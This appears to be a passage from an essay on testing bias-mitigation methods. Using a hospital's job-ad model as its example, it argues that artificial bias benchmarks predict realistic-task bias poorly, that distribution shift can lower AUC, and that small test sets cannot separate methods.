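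Zhu and colleagues describe a hospital that wants to show an advertisement for a surgeon's job to the right people. The hospital could reasonably argue that a method's performance on tweets or Facebook posts doesn't matter to it, because it has only one task and can test each method on that.

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) provides good evidence for this objection. It compared three short, artificial tests of gender bias with three realistic uses: writing bedtime stories, describing imaginary users of a product, and producing exercises for learners of English. The middle of three sizes of Llama 2 was the least biased on all three artificial tests. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected from picking a size at random. The realistic tasks also agreed poorly with each other, so testing on bedtime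 stories would not have helped someone who needed language exercises. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues likewise advise engineers to test the application itself.

A test on one task can still mislead if all the data come from the same source. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) trained ordinary models on four datasets, including one of online comments, in which an irrelevant attribute helped to predict the label. On test data without that link, the models' AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) fell by 0.10 to 0.25. The hospital's applicants may change in a similar way, for example if more women train as surgeons. A test set drawn from last year's applicants would not show how such a change affects the model, but the hospital could resample its data to make balanced and reversed versions.

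The hospital's own test may also be too small to separate the methods. With 20 female surgeons in the test set and a true positive rate of 60%, the standard error is 11 points, so the hospital could easily miss a 5-point difference between two methods. Published results on similar tasks, in this case occupation classification with many classes and unequal groups, can help it decide which methods to try first. It could safely ignore INLP's success on 2,883 Facebook posts.
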